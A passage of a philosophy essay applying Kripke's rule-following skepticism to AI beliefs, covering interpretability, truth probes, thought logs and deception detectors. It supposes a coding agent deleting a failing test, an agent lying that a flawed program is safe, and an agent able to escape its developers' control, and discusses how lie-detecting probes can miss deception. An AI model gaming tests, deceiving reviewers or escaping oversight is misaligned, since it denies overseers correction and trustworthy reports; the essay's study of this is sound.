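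- *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports a less reassuring result. When its researchers varied reasonable choices of method, they obtained circuits that were not interchangeable.
- Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, altered groups of 12 neurons to change a model's answer, for example from "Scar" to "Simba" in a question about *The Lion King*. In 17 of the 28 cases where a whole group changed the preferred answer, two sets of neurons with no members in common could each do so alone.

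*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves a more extreme result, similar to Putnam's argument about the rock. Under mild conditions, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network if the matching can be as complicated as we like. In experiments, even networks with random weights matched almost perfectly. To avoid this, we have to allow only simple matchings. The circles that Nanda and colleagues and Feucht and colleagues found still count, because simple linear measurements are enough to detect them. But preferring simple matchings is a choice, like Lewis's preference for natural properties, and a skeptic can ask what justifies it.

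Some seemingly rival accounts of a network are compatible. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that one circuit has different interpretations at different levels of abstraction, so a network can use the Clock method and also, described more abstractly, combine remainders. The rival accounts of the XOR network do conflict, since they assign different operations to the same neuron. But the network computes XOR on all of these accounts, so the conflict makes it uncertain what its internal states stand for, not which answers it gives.

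### What does finding the algorithm settle?

We can answer the skeptic most completely for the network that adds modulo 113. It accepts only 12,769 pairs of numbers, so we can check its answer for every pair, and the skeptic can't appeal to pairs we have no way to check. We can also tell from its weights, though not from its answers alone, that it uses a general method and doesn't just store answers.

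Even here, the network's symbols could stand for different numbers. If we double every number modulo 113, then the sum 68 + 57 = 12 becomes 23 + 1 = 24, which is also correct. Every other sum stays correct too, so we have to look at how people use the network to say that one of its inputs stands for 68 and not 23.

Ordinary addition is harder because it has no largest number. We can still use an algorithm to specify what going on in the same way would require. Adding column by column repeats one step however long the numbers are, whereas a network that relies on remainders up to 100 needs new parts to tell 14 from 114, and still more for larger numbers. If we found the column procedure inside a network, we could say that its method extends to inaccessible numbers and that only its resources are limited. This would be better evidence for plus than any list of answers, and it would let us apply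 Lewis's appeal to naturalness to a definite procedure.

As with the hardware adder, though, whatever makes departing from the procedure a mistake has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from the network's training.

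## Which beliefs, and what understanding, would each answer give AI systems?

A network can add correctly without believing anything about numbers. A pocket calculator shows 125 when someone enters 68 + 57, but few people would say it believes that the sum is 125. A belief has content and combines with desires to guide action. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore look for internal states in a language model that represent the world, and for dispositions to act on them.

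They think the evidence for representations is strong. In Othello-GPT, the network trained on lists of Othello moves, researchers edited the activity that corresponded to a black piece on a square so that it corresponded to a white one. The network then favoured moves that were legal on the altered board. It also did equally well in games whose opening move was missing from its training data, so it wasn't just repeating games it had memorized.

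The evidence about action is less clear. A language model only produces text, but so does a person who does everything online, and we wouldn't doubt that such a person has beliefs. Developers can turn language models into agents by giving them tools. A coding agent can edit files, run tests and change its plan when a test fails. If it looks for a settings file in a particular folder, it is natural to say that it wants to repair the program and believes the file is there.

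Goldstein and Levinstein still hesitate, because a user sets the agent's goals, each session starts without memories of the last, and training and instructions shape its behaviour without producing one clear set of goals. But an employee also gets goals from a manager, and a person with severe amnesia still has beliefs about the room they are in. The lack of a clear set of goals is a more serious problem. If an agent's tendencies conflict, there may be no set of desires that explains most of what it does, which also makes it hard to say what it believes.

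### Beliefs in a text file

Some agents do have a lasting memory. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants all run on the language model GPT-3.5. A program records each agent's observations in a file, as English sentences. The model rates the importance of these sentences, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, which also goes into the file. One agent started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited everyone in town, asked what they would like to do at the party, and used their answers in its plans.

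Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this agent has beliefs according to most theories of belief. It is disposed to act in ways that would bring about the party if its beliefs were true. An interpreter who left out this goal would struggle to explain why the agent had those conversations. The agent even qualifies under the view that a belief must be something like a sentence in the head, because its file contains sentences that affect what it does.

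Functionalism alone doesn't settle whether the agent has beliefs, because it defines a belief as whatever plays a certain role without specifying the role. If we take the role from common sense, as Lewis did, the agent fits it well, since its designers built it to work that way. If we take the role from human psychology, the agent may have no beliefs, because a language model works so differently from a brain.

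The skeptic's question about content is harder for the Smallville agents. They have states that work like beliefs, but this doesn't settle what the beliefs are about. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that "their language of thought is English", but that establishes only what the sentences mean to us. What the agent believes depends on how the model uses them. A file can contain "68 + 57 = 125" whether the agent means addition or the redefined quus.

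### What each answer implies

The candidate answers to the skeptic differ over what settles this, so they also differ over which systems have determinate beliefs:

| What content depends on | A language model by itself | An agent built on one |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositions | Beliefs, if producing text counts as acting and its answers are stable | Beliefs about whatever its actions depend on |
| Internal role | Perhaps beliefs by the standards of common sense, but probably not by those of human psychology | A better fit with common sense, because memories and goals affect its plans |
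| Selection history | Beliefs about text, approval or the world, depending on what training rewarded | A stronger case for beliefs about the world, if training rewarded success at real tasks |
| Best interpretation | Beliefs within one conversation, where a single interpretation works well | Beliefs and goals that last for a whole task, though rival interpretations may remain |
| Conscious experience | No determinate beliefs if it feels nothing | The same, however well it plans |
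| No fact at all | No determinate beliefs | The same, and people have none either |

On a dispositional account, a machine's beliefs could be more determinate than ours. Nobody could live long enough to add two trillion-digit numbers, but an agent that can run code on a large computer could. Its dispositions would therefore rule out some versions of quus that a person's dispositions leave open, but not those that differ from addition only for numbers too large for the agent to add.

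If selection history determines content, the case for having beliefs about the world is stronger for a coding agent rewarded in training for making programs run than for a chatbot rewarded for pleasing people. This is because the actual state of the program helps explain the agent's reward.

A system might also have determinate beliefs that we can't put into words. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever imagine a community where people have begun to die younger and nobody knows why. Researchers feed medical records, weather patterns, crime reports and traffic data into an AI system. It finds a crucial factor and identifies some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure as instances of it. The factor may not be a disease or anything else we have a concept for.

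A system could have such contents even if it writes in English. If a credit-scoring system prints "Lucie is high risk", we still need an argument that this output means Lucie is high risk. Cappelen and Dever suggest we could look for the closest concept of our own, or introduce a new word for the system's category and learn to use it.

Lacking the words to report what a system means is a different problem from Kripke's, because some fact may still settle what the system means. But it makes Kripke's problem harder to solve in practice. If a state could have contents nobody has thought of, we can't establish its content by ruling out every alternative we can name.

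### Unstable answers and role-play

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the view that language models have beliefs. Slightly rewording a question can change a model's answer. If an engineer told you that a bridge was safe, then said it was not when you reworded the question slightly, you would doubt that the engineer had a settled belief about it.

They suggest that each conversation may involve a different agent with its own beliefs, or that a model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and give answers that don't match what it believes. Chalmers suggests looking at one topic at a time. If a model consistently gives the same answer on a topic, it seems to have a belief about it, which is true if the answer is right and false if it is wrong. If its answers vary, it may be in the state that the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between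 believing". Chalmers's approach seems the most reasonable, since people also have firm beliefs on some topics and waver on others.

Role-play makes it harder to tell what a model believes, even when its answers are consistent. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) gave Google's Gemini fictional roles, then told it to stop role-playing and asked about its identity. It almost always said it was Gemini. But when they told it in the prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very difficult to get any other answer. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect. They conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen had probably changed what it believed about itself. The comparison supports this conclusion, though a model might also treat "you are Qwen" as a stricter instruction than "pretend you are Qwen".

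We can describe such cases without deciding whether a model really believes anything. In a talk at the Simons Foundation, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that language models have "quasi-beliefs". A system has a quasi-belief if treating it as having that belief helps us make sense of its behaviour and predict more of it. Interpretationists would call this a belief, but Chalmers leaves open whether it is one. He thinks the thing we talk to is tied to a conversation and its memory, and is neither the model nor the hardware. This would explain how the same model can produce opposite opinions in two conversations.

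In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita objects that explanations based on quasi-beliefs are hollow and may distract us from states unlike any that psychologists study. DeVita would instead describe how a system uses its stored information to get from a query to an output. This avoids the word "belief", but the problem of content remains because information is also about something.

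The prefix "quasi-" doesn't avoid that problem either. We can explain an agent's arithmetic by attributing quasi-beliefs about sums to it, but quasi-beliefs about the redefined function quus would explain the same answers.

### Keeping a log of a system's thoughts

Chalmers would like researchers to build a "thought logger", which would take the facts about how an AI system works, and perhaps about its surroundings, and list its beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time. A log of a chess program might include these entries:

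- Goal: to win this game.
- Judgment, with probability 0.8: moving the queen to f8 will win.
- Goal: to move the queen to f8.

The log has to record how the system combines concepts, as well as which ones it is using. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The log also has to record whether the system wants an outcome or only expects it. A complete list of the system's attitudes might be infinite, so Chalmers suggests recording only the active or important ones.

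He considers several existing methods, none of which yet produces such a log:

- **Editing stored facts.** Researchers altered a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people to fly to Rome to see it. But it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", so it had hardly acquired an ordinary belief.
- **Probes for whole statements.** A probe is a classifier trained on a network's internal activity. Some probes can work out from this activity that Greg lives in Italy, but only because researchers decided beforehand to look for names and countries.
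- **Sparse autoencoders.** These networks separate a model's activity into millions of features without anyone choosing them beforehand. Many features correspond to concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge, but few seem to correspond to complete thoughts.
- **Written reasoning.** Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. This already consists of sentences, but it can misdescribe why the model gave its answer.

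Better methods might not be enough, because the 2026 conference abstract *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* argues that there may be no unique log to recover. If a system has whatever attitudes best make sense of its behaviour and internal organisation, several incompatible sets may do so equally well, and the log would then depend on the interpreter's choices. The abstract concludes that we must either find stricter constraints on interpretation or give up this approach to belief.

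How much this matters depends on how the rival logs differ. Suppose a coding agent deletes a test that its program keeps failing. Here are two logs that explain why:

| | Log A | Log B |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | To do what the user wants | To have every test pass |
| Belief | The user wants only to see every test pass | The user will not notice the deletion |

We can test log A against log B by telling the agent that we want the fault repaired but won't check its work. The agent should repair the fault if log A is correct, and delete the test again if log B is correct. Researchers can run this experiment thousands of times with small variations.

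Other rivals make the same predictions in every situation. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who says they left their keycard at home. There may be no precise answer to whether they believe it is in the bedroom, in a coat pocket or on some flat surface, but we can still predict that they will look for it at home. This kind of indeterminacy makes a log only slightly less useful.

The dangerous rivals differ only in situations that nobody can safely create, such as one where an agent could permanently escape its developers' control. They are like plus and the redefined quus, except that an agent might one day reach a situation where the rivals differ. To choose between them before then, we would have to examine the mechanism behind the agent's behaviour.

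### A probe with two readings

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes a common strategy for detecting lies, which is to look for an AI system's beliefs in its internal states and compare them with what it says. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, researchers argued in two 2023 studies that language models distinguish internally between true and false statements. In 2024 Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argued that these studies were flawed. Researchers have since trained probes for deception as well as for truth, but even when a probe fits all its training data, what it detects can remain unclear.

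Suppose a network contains two measurable features. The feature *t* is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, while *p* is 1 for statements that most people would call true and −1 for the rest. A simple probe combines them:

> score = *a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × *p*

A positive score means "true" and a negative score means "false". Researchers train the probe on a thousand statements that people get right, such as "Paris is in France". Since *t* and *p* are equal for all of these, the score is correct whatever the value of *a*. "Bats are blind", which is false although many people believe it, shows the difference:

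| Statement | *t* | *p* | Score if *a* = 1 | Score if *a* = ½ | Score if *a* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fish live in trees | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Bats are blind | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

We can't tell from the training data whether the probe detects truth or popular opinion. Researchers often also train probes to have small weights. If they do this by minimising *a*² + (1 − *a*)², they get *a* = ½, and the probe doesn't classify claims about bats as either true or false.

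More examples help, as they did with the original quus. Researchers can add popular misconceptions to the training data, which rules out *p*. But the probe might then detect what experts would say. To separate truth from expert opinion, we would need statements that experts get wrong, and we can't label those until somebody discovers the mistake. Chalmers notes that, in general, training a probe requires us to know the right answers already. This problem is more pressing than that of sums nobody can do, because a model may soon have to judge something no expert has checked, such as whether a program contains an undiscovered flaw.

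A newer method uses an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's internal activity. Goldstein and Levinstein report that such oracles work far beyond their training examples. We would still have to check an oracle's answers about a model's beliefs against cases where we already know what the model believes.

Functionalists can make some progress by asking what each feature does. Suppose changing *p* affects only what a model tells people, while changing *t* affects how it repairs a program. The repair works only if the model is right about the program, so *t* is the better candidate for its belief. But this test requires two separate features. If the network has only one, which mixes truth with opinion, the model may have a state that is not quite a belief about either.

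### Detecting deception

The difference matters most when developers use a probe as a lie detector. Suppose a coding agent has found a flaw that no reviewer would notice, and reports that the program is safe. A probe for truth would flag the report. The reviewers would also call the program safe, so a probe for expert opinion would miss this lie and any others that people can't catch for themselves.

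To test a deception detector, developers need examples where they know that a model is deceiving someone, and Smith and colleagues argue that developers don't have enough. The most dangerous kind is strategic deception, where a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. Much behaviour that looks strategic may have a simpler explanation. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may want its owner to think it needs the toilet, or may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining in the same way at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, the simpler explanation is more likely.

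Fiction also makes it harder to tell whether a model is lying. In one test, a prompt casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House, and the president asks whether there has been a security breach. The prompt indicated that there had been, but Gemini denied it while describing its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. The test counts this as dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini believed it was in that situation, and an actor who says something false on stage isn't lying.

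Researchers could test a deception detector using only cases where a model's written reasoning states an intention to deceive. But a detector that passed this test might just be recognising the statement, and would then miss a model that didn't write down its intention. Researchers can also try to give a model a known belief by training it on documents that present a falsehood as fact. This works for only some falsehoods, so they still have to find out what the model believes.

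We usually work out beliefs from actions and desires together. If a hungry animal walks past a box, we conclude that it doesn't know there is food inside. This is harder with a chatbot, because we are unsure of its desires as well as its beliefs, and nearly all it does is say things. Smith and colleagues suggest that AI agents may provide clearer evidence, because what they do can contradict what they say.

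### Understanding without belief

Understanding and belief can come apart. You can understand the claim that bats are blind without believing it, and a student can believe a formula that a teacher wrote on the board without understanding it. Goldstein and Levinstein mention a scheme by Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz that separates three kinds of understanding in a language model:

- **Conceptual understanding:** the model has internal features that correspond to things or properties.
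- **Understanding the state of the world:** it keeps track of how those things happen to be connected.
- **Principled understanding:** it has a compact mechanism that links many facts, so it doesn't have to memorise each one.

By this standard, the small network that learned to add modulo 113 ended up with some principled understanding, since it replaced its memorised answers with a general method. It is hard to credit the network with beliefs, because it has no goals that its answers could serve. By contrast, a Smallville agent might believe the sentence "the party is on February 14" and act on it for days while understanding very little about parties.

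Some people think that understanding also requires a conscious sense of grasping something, which would mean that a machine without conscious experience can't understand anything. But people sometimes feel sure that they understand a proof and then can't apply it to the next problem, so we test their understanding with new cases. A network that passes such a test hasn't just memorised its answers, though the skeptic can still ask whether it understands addition or the redefined quus.

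### Does the skeptic count against machines in particular?

If Kripke's skeptical argument shows that AI systems have no determinate beliefs, it shows the same about people. Applied to a language model, the argument is that nothing in its weights or behaviour settles whether it means plus or quus, so it means neither and has no determinate beliefs about sums. The skeptic argues the same way about people, and none of the steps depends on whether the thinker has neurons or computer chips.

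Anyone who thinks people have determinate beliefs must reject some step in the skeptic's argument, and can't then use the whole argument against machines. List (2025) takes a similar view of free will in *Can AI systems have free will?*. List points out that people also consist of mindless parts, and proposes to judge AI systems by the same criteria as humans and animals.

Someone might reply that I can be sure that I mean addition, even if I can't say what this consists in, but that I have no such assurance about a machine. This is a fair reason to be more confident about people, but not to deny that machines have beliefs, because whatever fact makes me mean addition might also hold of a machine.

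To restore a difference between people and machines, one needs a further premise. Several are available:

- Only conscious experience makes content determinate, and AI systems have no experience.
- Facts about meaning are basic, and they hold of people but not of machines.
- Human thought goes beyond anything physical, as Ramos-Díaz argues about logic and mathematics.
- Content requires a history of natural selection or learning that training doesn't provide.
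- Beliefs require stable desires and behaviour, which AI systems lack.

Each premise needs its own defence, which Kripke's skeptic doesn't provide. The premise about experience would exclude every machine that feels nothing, but it is hard to see how a feeling could distinguish plus from the redefined quus. Calling meaning basic doesn't explain why only people should have it. The premise about history seems too strong, since training can explain why a network has a mechanism that adds. But that premise may still exclude beliefs about the world in a model that learned only what people approve of.

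The premise about stability is the easiest to test. It bears more on whether a system has beliefs at all than on what those beliefs are about. It may be true of a chatbot that changes its answer whenever someone rephrases the question, but false of an agent that pursues one goal for days and corrects its own mistakes.
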